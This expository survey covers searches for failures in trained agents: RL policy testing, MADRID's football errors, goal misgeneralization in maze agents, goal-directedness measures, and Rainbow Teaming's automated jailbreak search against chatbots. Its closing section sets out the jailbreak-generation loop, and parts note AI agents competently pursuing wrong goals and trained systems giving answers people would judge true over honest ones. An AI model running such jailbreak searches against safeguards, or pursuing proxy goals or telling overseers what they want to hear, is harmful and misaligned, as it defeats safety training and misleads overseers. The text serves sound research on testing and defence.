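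Q-DEG's rule would hide most failures this severe, because an instruction with a 5.85% chance of success fails four times in a row about 79% of the time. Such low success could also mean that some instructions no longer clearly describe the task, a problem Srikanth and colleagues designed their fitness function to avoid. To check this, a tester could ask people to carry out the instructions, or at least to say what they think each one means.

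## Trained control and football policies

Researchers originally used quality-diversity search to find many different policies for one environment, such as ones that steer a robot out of a maze by different routes. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues instead keep one trained policy fixed and search for starting conditions that make it fail. The descriptor still records how the policy behaves, so they could reuse descriptors that other researchers had designed for comparing policies.

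They tested three small policies, each of which runs quickly in simulation.

| Task | What the search changes | Descriptor | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | The sideways and vertical force on a spacecraft at the start | Horizontal position and vertical speed when the craft first touches the ground | Crashing or leaving the screen |
| Bipedal Walker | The order of pits, steps, stumps and flat stretches on a course | Average distance from the goal and average angle of the body | The body hitting the ground |
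| Taxi | The starting squares of a taxi and its passenger, and the destination | Number of actions to pick up the passenger, and then to drop them off | Hitting a wall or taking an illegal action |

A pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance, because a near miss looks the same as an easy success. Mazouni and colleagues therefore searched for starting conditions that made the policy's total reward as low as possible. They also fixed the simulator's random seed, so the same start always led to the same result and one run per start was enough. They acknowledge that this limits the search to failures that occur with that seed.

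### Counting the failures

Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and with MDPFuzz, an earlier method for testing policies. MDPFuzz mutates starting conditions and keeps a mutant if the policy earns less reward than before, or if the run passes through an unfamiliar sequence of states. It measures unfamiliarity using a statistical model of the states seen so far. The researchers ran each method with ten seeds and 5,000 tests per seed. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing.

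| Method | Bipedal Walker | Lunar Lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +30% | up to +206% | up to +12% |
| Novelty search | +56% | up to +152% | −23% |
| MDPFuzz | +17% | about the same | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty search varied much more from run to run, probably because it depends heavily on the random candidates it starts with.

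MDPFuzz is a weaker baseline than it seems. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious bugs in its original code and rebuilt it from scratch. A simpler version that ignored unfamiliarity found at least as many failures as the full method on all seven tasks. On most tasks, MDPFuzz spent more time calculating unfamiliarity than running the policy.

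In the replication, Mazouni and colleagues tested a Lunar Lander policy from the same public collection on four million evenly spaced starts, and it failed on about 0.5% of them. At that rate, random testing would find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests, and a 206% increase would bring the total to about 75.

### Different landings, same crash

To measure diversity, Mazouni and colleagues sorted every method's results into a 50 × 50 grid and counted the cells that held at least one failure. The gain was clear only on Lunar Lander, where MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing and novelty search in 138% more. On Bipedal Walker, both methods found more failures than random testing but not in significantly more cells, so the additional failures mostly repeated behaviour that random testing had also covered.

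Even on Lunar Lander, the number of failing cells grew by slightly less than the number of failures. The search therefore found a wider variety of failures mainly because it found more failures, not because each one was more likely to be new.

Mazouni and colleagues also compared the final states of failed runs, using the average distance from each state to its three nearest neighbours. On Lunar Lander, this distance was up to 30% smaller for the quality-diversity methods than for random testing, so their final states were less varied even though their failures looked more varied on the grid.

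Their explanation is that the descriptor records the first contact with the ground, but the run continues. The craft may touch down away from the landing pad and then try to glide towards it. It could touch down at many places and speeds, yet hit the same edge of the terrain each time. The grid would put these runs in many cells, although they all end in the same crash. MDPFuzz showed the opposite, with slightly more varied crashes after similar touchdowns.

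This is a plausible reading of the two measures, but the paper does not trace individual runs to confirm it. Some of the 30% fall could also come from MAP-Elites finding about three times as many failures as random testing, because points get closer together when more of them share the same space. Tripling the number of points spread evenly over a flat area brings neighbours about 42% closer, with no loss of variety. Comparing equal-sized random samples of failures from each method would remove this effect.

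The two measures also gave different rankings on Taxi. MDPFuzz found the fewest failures, but their final states were up to 50% more spread out than those of the failures random testing found.

### Four ways to describe a walk

Mazouni and colleagues repeated the Bipedal Walker experiment with four pairs of descriptors taken from earlier work on the same task. That work had proposed features such as the force on the joints, the movement of the hips and how often both feet leave the ground.

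MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing, depending on the pair. Novelty search ranged from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. MAP-Elites is steadier because it also selects for low reward, so it can still choose among starts when the descriptor is poor. Novelty search uses only the descriptor to decide which starts to keep.

Novelty search with the best pair beat MAP-Elites with any pair. But a tester would have to know beforehand which pair is best, and all four looked reasonable to the people who proposed them. Neither method, with any pair, covered significantly more failing cells than random testing.

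### Larger budgets and stronger policies

Two later studies tested the same method under different conditions. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each method 12 hours instead of a fixed number of tests, and used the simpler version of MDPFuzz. These are their results on Bipedal Walker:

| Method | Tests completed | Failures | Failures per 100 tests |
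|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 |
| Quality-diversity search | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 |

Quality-diversity search found the most failures per test, but it completed less than a third as many tests as random testing and found slightly fewer failures in total. The rate per test matters more when each test is slow. On the driving simulator CARLA, every method completed only about 2,000 tests, and quality-diversity search found 195 failures on average, compared with 157 for random testing and 291 for MDPFuzz. However, the results of the two guided methods varied so much between the five runs that these averages are a weak basis for ranking them.

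Kang and colleagues count two failures as different if the runs differ in their start or their path, so thousands of failures may come from a few faults. When they grouped the walker's failed runs by similarity, quality-diversity search and random testing each averaged about 16 groups, and MDPFuzz averaged 13.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) tested policies that fail on fewer than 0.5% of random starts. It measured how many tests each method needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 runs.

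| Task | Random testing | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 492 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 567 |
| Humanoid (a walking robot with arms and legs) | 1,261 | 1,789 |
| Mountain Car (building momentum to climb a hill) | 2,177 | 656 |

The rewards explain much of this. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so rewards can't guide the search until it finds a failure. In Lunar Lander, some successful runs also earn low rewards, so searching for low rewards can lead to starts that the policy handles well. In Mountain Car, low-reward starts surround the failures, so the same approach leads to the failures.

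In the Cart Pole run that Lin and colleagues plotted, MAP-Elites also missed a cluster of failures. After finding some failures, it concentrated on mutating them and barely searched other parts of the input space. Better descriptors might have helped, since Lin and colleagues had adapted its settings for Cart Pole, Humanoid and Mountain Car from those for Taxi.

The paper's own method spreads tests evenly and starts with the conditions that people expect to be hardest, such as a fast-moving cart. It found the first Cart Pole failure after about 63 tests. In Mountain Car, the failures were not quite where the researchers expected, and the method needed 444 tests, compared with 96 for MDPFuzz.

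### Football positions and reference policies

A policy may also fail because the start is impossible, as in the walled-off maze. The Bipedal Walker courses avoid this because the obstacles are far enough apart to be passable. Kang and colleagues instead ran a second, very reliable policy on each failing start and counted the failure only if that policy succeeded.

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (MADRID), Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) make the second policy part of the search. They test TiZero, a policy that plays simulated football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster, partly by playing against itself, and had beaten earlier methods by a large margin. It controls the ten outfield players of a team, each acting separately on its own observations.

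A level sets the starting coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Play stops when either team scores or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. The archive has three axes. Two give the position of the ball, dividing the pitch into 160 cells. The third lists 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. The archive has 8,160 cells in total.

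For a level $\theta$, a reference policy $\pi_R$ and the target $\pi_T$, the fitness is

$$\text{regret}_\theta \approx V_\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V_\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

The first policy in each bracket controls one team and the second controls its opponents. $V$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. Football is partly random in this simulator, so Samvelyan and colleagues averaged the result over four attempts. Here is an example with invented results:

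| Policy controlling the first team | Results of four attempts against TiZero | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bot | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| TiZero | 0, −1, 0, 0 | −0.25 |

The estimated regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1. The maximum is 2, which occurs when the reference policy always scores from a position where TiZero always concedes.

MADRID then works much like MAP-Elites. A mutation shifts the players and the ball slightly, and the new level keeps its parent's reference policy. In practice, Samvelyan and colleagues used CMA-ME, the MAP-Elites variant that CaDRE also uses. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days.

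The MADRID paper compares its method with two simpler searches. The first drew random positions and kept no archive, and its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero plays better than the reference policies from most positions. The second kept the archive but filled it with new random positions instead of mutating stored ones. It did nearly as well as MADRID early on, then fell behind, which is good evidence that mutating stored positions helps. The paper doesn't compare MADRID with a search that simply maximised regret, so the experiment doesn't show what the archive itself contributes.

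In about 90% of the levels MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other attempts ended without a goal.

### The tactical errors

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the levels with the highest regret and described 11 kinds of error. The table gives six of them.

| Situation | What TiZero does | What the reference policy does |
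|---|---|---|
| A teammate is offside | Passes to that player and gives away a free kick | Keeps the ball, runs at the goal and scores |
| TiZero has the ball and could counterattack | Shoots into its own goal | Counterattacks and often scores |
| An opponent moves slowly with the ball | Tries to block the opponent's path instead of tackling | As the opponent, walks past three defenders and scores |
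| The angle to the goal is narrow | Shoots, and the goalkeeper blocks the ball | Moves to a better position before shooting |
| A teammate is better placed to score | Keeps the ball and shoots | Passes to the teammate |
| There is a clear chance in front of the goal | Shoots while sprinting and often misses | Stops sprinting before the shot |

In other levels, a player ran back and forth pointlessly, or the whole team retreated while the ball was near the opponents' goal. None of these errors was a descriptor. The archive contained varied situations, and people worked out what had gone wrong in them, as with the joystick failures that Fontaine and Nikolaidis found.

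The ball's position separates attacking errors from defensive ones fairly well, but when two different errors start from the same area, their shared cell can keep only one. The third axis, the reference policy, lessens this problem because each policy has its own 160 cells. For example, TiZero's reluctance to pass showed up in comparisons with the bots, which regularly pass to better-placed teammates.

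Samvelyan and colleagues do not report how many levels each error accounts for, or whether the simpler searches would have exposed the same 11 errors. The comparison so far shows that MADRID finds positions with higher regret, but not that it finds more kinds of error.

### What a reference policy adds and what it hides

A reference policy that reliably does better proves that better play was possible, like the reference driver in a traffic test. Developers can also see what the better play looks like, which they can't learn from a low score. For example, if TiZero passes to an offside player, they can watch the reference policy keep the ball and score. The reference policy doesn't have to be stronger overall, so old versions and simple bots are useful.

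*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also compares several policies, but it selects tests that are hard for policies in general, so that testers can reuse them on new ones. MADRID looks for positions that are hard for one policy and easier for another, so it would discard a position where every policy fails.

Samvelyan and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound on the true regret, because the best possible policy may do much better than any of the 51 reference policies. The estimate's main weakness is that it is zero when every reference policy makes the same mistake as TiZero. This is quite likely for some mistakes, since 48 of the reference policies are earlier versions of TiZero from the same training. Policies trained by other methods, or skilled people, might reveal these shared errors.

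TiZero also controls the opponents in both halves of the calculation. High regret may therefore mean that TiZero attacks badly, or that the reference policy can get past TiZero's defence, as it does with the slow-running opponent. A developer cannot tell which from the regret alone, and knowing which would not show how TiZero would do against a different opponent.

With four attempts, the regret estimate can also be far off by chance. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy are equally good and each scores half the time from some position, while neither ever concedes. The true regret is 0, but the estimate will be 0.5 or more about one time in seven. Because each cell keeps its highest estimate, lucky results tend to stay in the archive. Enhanced POET needed a stricter transfer test for a similar reason. A tester could replay the stored levels with new random seeds before counting them as weaknesses.

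The measure also favours errors that quickly lead to a goal. Losing the ball in midfield may be a serious mistake over a full match, but it seldom changes the score within 128 steps. This may partly explain why regret was highest with the ball near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. Finally, the search generates the players' starting positions, some of which may never occur in a real match. Regret shows that TiZero could have played such a position better, but not how often the position would come up in a match.

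## Cheese mazes: telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that does badly on a level may lack the skill to do better, or it may be skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of the second problem, which they call goal misgeneralization, in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. The agent learns a proxy goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, then competently pursues it in situations where the two goals call for different behaviour. In a capability failure, the agent does nothing sensible in the new situation. The difference matters because an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, while an agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

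### Coins, corners and keys

The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

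Similar results appeared in three mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In the third maze, agents earned points for opening chests with keys. They trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

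In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that repeated the CoinRun experiment, had the same success after spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level. Reliance on location was harder to remove in the corner maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

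### Levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training can produce such an agent. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under the true goal, and $\tilde V_\theta(\pi)$ its average return under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal:

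$$\arg\max_{\pi} \tilde V_\theta(\pi) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V_\theta(\pi)$$

A level is distinguishing, by a margin $C$, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. In the corner maze, levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. A level is also non-distinguishing if walls cut off the cheese, since every policy then gets a true return of 0.

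Training on non-distinguishing levels never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy goal optimally. The risk therefore depends on $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in training, and $\beta$, their share in deployment. The worrying case is $\alpha$ close to 0 and $\beta$ close to 1.

Standard training tries to maximise the average return over the training levels. In practice it stops at a policy that is only nearly optimal, within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the best average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and prove that, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and satisfies

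$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{train}}(\pi') - \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - \beta C$$

Suppose 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $C$ is 0.9. A policy that always goes to the corner loses nothing on 99% of the training levels and at most 1 on each of the rest, so its average training loss is at most 0.01. This is small enough for training to accept the policy, but in deployment it loses more than 0.9 per level.

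This theorem shows that training can end with such a policy, not that it will. The outcome also depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

Their other theorem concerns training that minimises the worst-case regret. Let $\text{regret}_\Lambda(\pi)$ be the average regret over a distribution of levels $\Lambda$. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, then its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any deployment distribution over the same space of levels:

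$$\max_{\Lambda} \text{regret}_\Lambda(\pi) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} \text{regret}_\Lambda(\pi') + \varepsilon \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi') - \varepsilon$$

The policy sees the whole level, so a single policy can in principle play every level optimally, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy with worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$ also has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, including the one in deployment. The corner-seeking policy in the example has a regret above 0.9 on some levels, so it does not meet the criterion, however rare those levels were in training. Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible shift must have a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$.

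The guarantee covers only levels in the specified space, and it depends on the reward being correct on the distinguishing levels. It also weakens when the agent sees only part of a level, because some regret is then unavoidable.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including about facts that its developers cannot observe. Developers cannot reward this honesty directly, and the paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give answers that people would judge to be true. The theorem about regret avoids this problem by assuming that the right kind of level exists and has a reliable reward.

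### How training methods choose levels

**Domain randomization** draws every level from a fixed generator. If 1% of the generator's levels are distinguishing, about 1% of the levels the agent trains on will be too.

Dennis and colleagues developed their two-agent estimate of regret for a training method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). A separate network designs the levels. The designer and the second agent both get reward when the second agent outscores the first, while the first agent learns to close the gap. The weakness is that the designer may get no reward for moving the cheese if both agents have learned to go to the corner.

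**Prioritized level replay** keeps a buffer of levels. The version Abdel Sadek and colleagues used sometimes draws new levels, estimates the agent's regret on them without training, and stores those with the highest estimates. At other times it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their estimates. The method can repeat rare levels many times, but it can only store levels the generator has made.

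**ACCEL** (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) adds mutation by making small random edits to the levels the agent has just trained on and storing the edited copies if their estimated regret is high. It works somewhat like MAP-Elites without a grid, because it compares all levels by regret and has no descriptor to stop the buffer from filling with similar ones.

Prioritized level replay and ACCEL both need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate is the agent's best return so far on a level minus its latest average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an exact version, which computes the best possible return from the shortest paths through the maze. This is feasible in small mazes but not in most environments.

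### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of the three mazes on a 13 by 13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
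| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal. More training helped a little. In the dish maze, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, these agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy goal after 200 million steps. With lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match most of the regret methods at 200 million.

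The dish maze results also depend heavily on which features are easy for the network to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input and gave the cheese only one, to make the dish more tempting. When the dish also had only one layer, all the methods, including randomization, were fairly robust.

The regret methods needed smaller shares of distinguishing levels in most settings. In the corner maze, all of them learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed even fewer. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every share above zero. The methods worked by selecting distinguishing levels far more often than the generator made them. But when the researchers moved the cheese from square to square in a single maze, some agents trained with these methods still failed at particular positions.

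In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. This estimate stays too low until the agent has done well on a level at least once, which was unlikely to happen by luck on distinguishing levels because they have only 3 chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage because the biased estimates misdirected it even more than they misdirected prioritized level replay.

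In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting point, but they could not move the cheese, so ACCEL could multiply distinguishing levels but not create them from ordinary ones. With edits that could move the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the generator made no distinguishing levels. Similarly, a search for failures can't expose a wrong goal if its mutations never change the feature that separates that goal from the intended one.

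The researchers also tried using raw failure instead of regret. For most training mixes, about 80% of the stored corner-maze levels were then unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

### Scoring three agents on one level

Regret is a good training signal because it leads the agent to improve whatever the cause of its failure. A tester who wants to know the cause needs more than regret. Imagine a maze with the cheese in the middle, where an agent could reach either the cheese or the corner, and each goal pays 1 for success. Three agents try it:

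| Agent | True return | Proxy return | Raw failure | Regret | Proxy minus true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cheese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Goes to the corner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wanders and reaches neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The corner-seeker and the wanderer get the same score on both raw failure and regret. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related criticism of any measure that compares an agent with the best possible one. An agent can fall short of the optimum and still be useful, so we can't tell from the shortfall whether it did harm. They suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. That comparison would not separate the corner-seeker from the wanderer either, because both earn 0, and so does a maze with no agent in it.

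Proxy return minus true return separates a wrong goal from a lack of skill, and a search could use it as fitness. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a similar check after training. Their agents did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in levels that distinguish it from the true goal, which is good evidence that they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn.

An agent can score high on this measure by luck. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line and found that even an agent acting at random usually reached one of the goal objects before time ran out. Suppose the corner is close to the starting point, and a random agent reaches it in 70% of attempts but finds the cheese in only 20%. The random agent scores 0.5, although it has no goal. A tester could correct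 for this by subtracting the score of a random agent on the same level. The random agent would then score 0, while the corner-seeker would still score 0.5. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline in CoinRun, calculating how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible to it. Even agents that had trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicted, so they were not ignoring it completely.

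The bigger problem is that someone has to name the proxy goal in advance. A search that rewards visits to the corner will not discover an agent that goes to the nearest dish. The tester could give each of several candidate goals its own row in the archive, much as MADRID does with its reference policies, but the archive would still include only goals that someone had thought of. Some proxies are also hard to define. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could not easily define one for Keys and Chests, so they reported the average number of keys the agent was carrying.

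### Success on one level and failure on an easier copy

One way to avoid naming the proxy is to search for pairs of levels. Let $S(\theta)$ be the agent's success rate on a level, and let $\theta'$ be a copy with one small change that makes it no harder, such as moving the cheese closer to the start. The fitness of the pair is

$$f(\theta, \theta') = S(\theta) - S(\theta')$$

Suppose the original maze has the cheese in the corner, and the copy has it halfway there, down a short side passage. With invented success rates, the three agents score as follows:

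| Agent | Cheese in the corner | Cheese closer | Fitness of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cheese | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wanders | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The pair exposes the corner-seeker without the tester having to mention corners. The road search DeepJanus also looks for similar pairs, but it doesn't require the failure to be on the easier road. Q-DEG's rule would score the copy 0 because the corner-seeker fails every attempt on it, but a search for such pairs would keep it. The tester can find the shortest path to the cheese to check that the copy is solvable.

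A high score still does not prove that the agent has a wrong goal. The agent may fail on the copy because it doesn't recognise cheese against a different background, or because it has memorised a single path. Langosco and colleagues describe a policy that has learned one route from a fixed start to a fixed goal and acts randomly anywhere else. This policy would also succeed on the original and fail on the copy. Moving the starting point as well would help distinguish an agent that seeks the corner from one that memorised a path, because only the first would still reach the corner. The tester would have to record where the agent ends up, so the final position would be a useful descriptor.

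Comparing a pair of levels also fails to reveal a wrong goal when the change between them doesn't affect the feature the agent pursues. An agent that goes to anything yellow succeeds on both levels if the cheese is yellow in both.

### Measuring whether behaviour has a goal

Another option is to measure how goal-directed the agent's behaviour looks. The wanderer should score low, and the agents that head for the cheese or the corner should score high. Regret can then separate the cheese-seeker from the corner-seeker.

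Langosco and colleagues build this into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. They compare two explanations of a path $\tau$. One is that it came from an agent pursuing some goal $R$, and the other is that it came from a device $d$, a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it. Each explanation averages over many possible goals or rules, weighted by how plausible they are beforehand:

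$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\, \eta(d)$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agent}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{device}}$ for its paths.

They tested the definition on a 20 by 20 grid. Paths that led to the wrong place fit the agent explanation far better than the device explanation, with average log-probabilities of −14.1 and −30. Paths that imitated a capability failure fit the device explanation slightly better, with averages of −69 for the device and −72 for the agent. The resulting probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for the wrong goal and 0.067 for the capability failure.

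A search could multiply this probability by regret. If both failing agents have a regret of 1, the corner-seeker would score about 1 and the wanderer about 0.07. An agent that reaches the cheese has no regret, so it would score 0.

The evidence for this measure is limited because the paths came from scripts that Langosco and colleagues wrote, not from trained agents. The wrong-goal script always took the shortest route, and the capability-failure script moved at random unless it came across a familiar path. Trained agents are likely to fall somewhere in between. The measure also does not fully remove the need to list the proxy goal in advance. The set of possible goals included every open square of the grid, so it contained the wrong destination even though nobody had singled it out. It would not contain a goal such as collecting as many keys as possible. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge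 that choosing a useful set of goals is generally hard and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares how well two models predict what a policy does. One model chooses among the available actions at random. The other, $\pi_\beta$, favours actions that serve a goal $U$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it does so. For a policy $\pi$ that chooses among $|A|$ actions at each step $t$,

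$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \left( \log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|} \right) \right]$$

Their example is a mouse that makes a single move, left or right, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-seeking model predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. Its MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

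Here is the same calculation for three mice, with two different goals:

| Mouse | MEG for reaching the cheese | MEG for reaching the left side |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

The tester doesn't have to know which goal to try, because MacDermott and colleagues also define MEG for a whole class of possible goals, as the highest value for any goal in the class. They tested this in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a region of one to four squares. As the region grew, MEG for the goal that defined the reward fell, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. MEG for the best-fitting goal, which was narrower, stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region.

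A search could use MEG for the best-fitting goal, multiplied by regret, as its fitness, but it would have to deal with several weaknesses.

- The result depends on which variables the goals can refer to. MEG can miss a goal that concerns something nobody measured. If the goals can refer to the agent's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. The left-going mouse is close to this case, since its position after one move only records which move it made. A mouse that always veers left because of an injured leg would also score 0.69.
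- Avoiding a goal scores as highly as pursuing it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 for reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance would fix this.
- Longer levels allow higher scores, because the maximum grows with the number of decisions. A search that maximised MEG would drift toward long levels unless it divided the score by that maximum.
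- The measure reflects only the situations the policy reaches. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they make different first moves and end up in different parts of the maze.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only in small experiments. They warn that it may require too much computation in complex environments, and that it requires running other policies in the environment as well as observing the one under test.

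Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good for getting cheese there, so an observer can't tell a mouse that wanders at random from one that is searching hard. MEG scores both mice 0 for reaching the cheese, which a tester should read as a lack of evidence about either mouse.

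A method by Everitt and colleagues first measures an agent's abilities in controlled tests, then works out the best it could achieve with them and compares its behaviour with that. A mouse that wanders because it has little ability would fall only slightly short of its best, while one that navigates well but heads for the corner would fall far short, because it could have reached the cheese. The method doesn't require naming a proxy goal, but the controlled tests must get the agent to use its abilities. A mouse that has learned only to go to the corner might seem unable to navigate in every test where the goal is somewhere else.

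Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese or any food, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. Similarly, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin might have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this on levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so moving right was the better description.

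## Rainbow Teaming: a grid of attacks on language models

MADRID searched for football positions that a trained policy plays badly. Some of the same researchers then adapted the method to language models in *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which searched for many different prompts that make a chatbot respond unsafely.

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. A prompt that gets past this training is called a jailbreak, and red-teaming means looking for such prompts to fix the weaknesses they exploit. People can write the prompts by hand, but this is slow. Earlier automated methods used one language model to write attacks on another. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, these methods tended to produce less varied attacks as the attacks became more successful, or needed a person to spell out each harmful request.

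### One prompt per cell

The archive is a grid of 100 cells, each holding one prompt. One axis lists ten risk categories, including fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, and the other lists ten attack styles, including slang, role play and misspelled words. The search uses three language models: a mutator that rewrites prompts, the target, and a judge. Samvelyan and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 70B for both the mutator and the judge.

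The search needs no existing collection of attacks. A language model writes a first set of prompts for the risk categories and rewrites them in the various attack styles. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random to be the parent.
2. Separately, pick the cell that the new prompt should compete for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
3. Have the mutator rewrite the parent twice, first to fit the cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
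4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the new prompt to the target model and record the response.
6. Have the judge compare this response with the one that the cell's current prompt drew. If the new response is more unsafe, the new prompt takes over the cell. If the cell is empty, the new prompt goes straight in.

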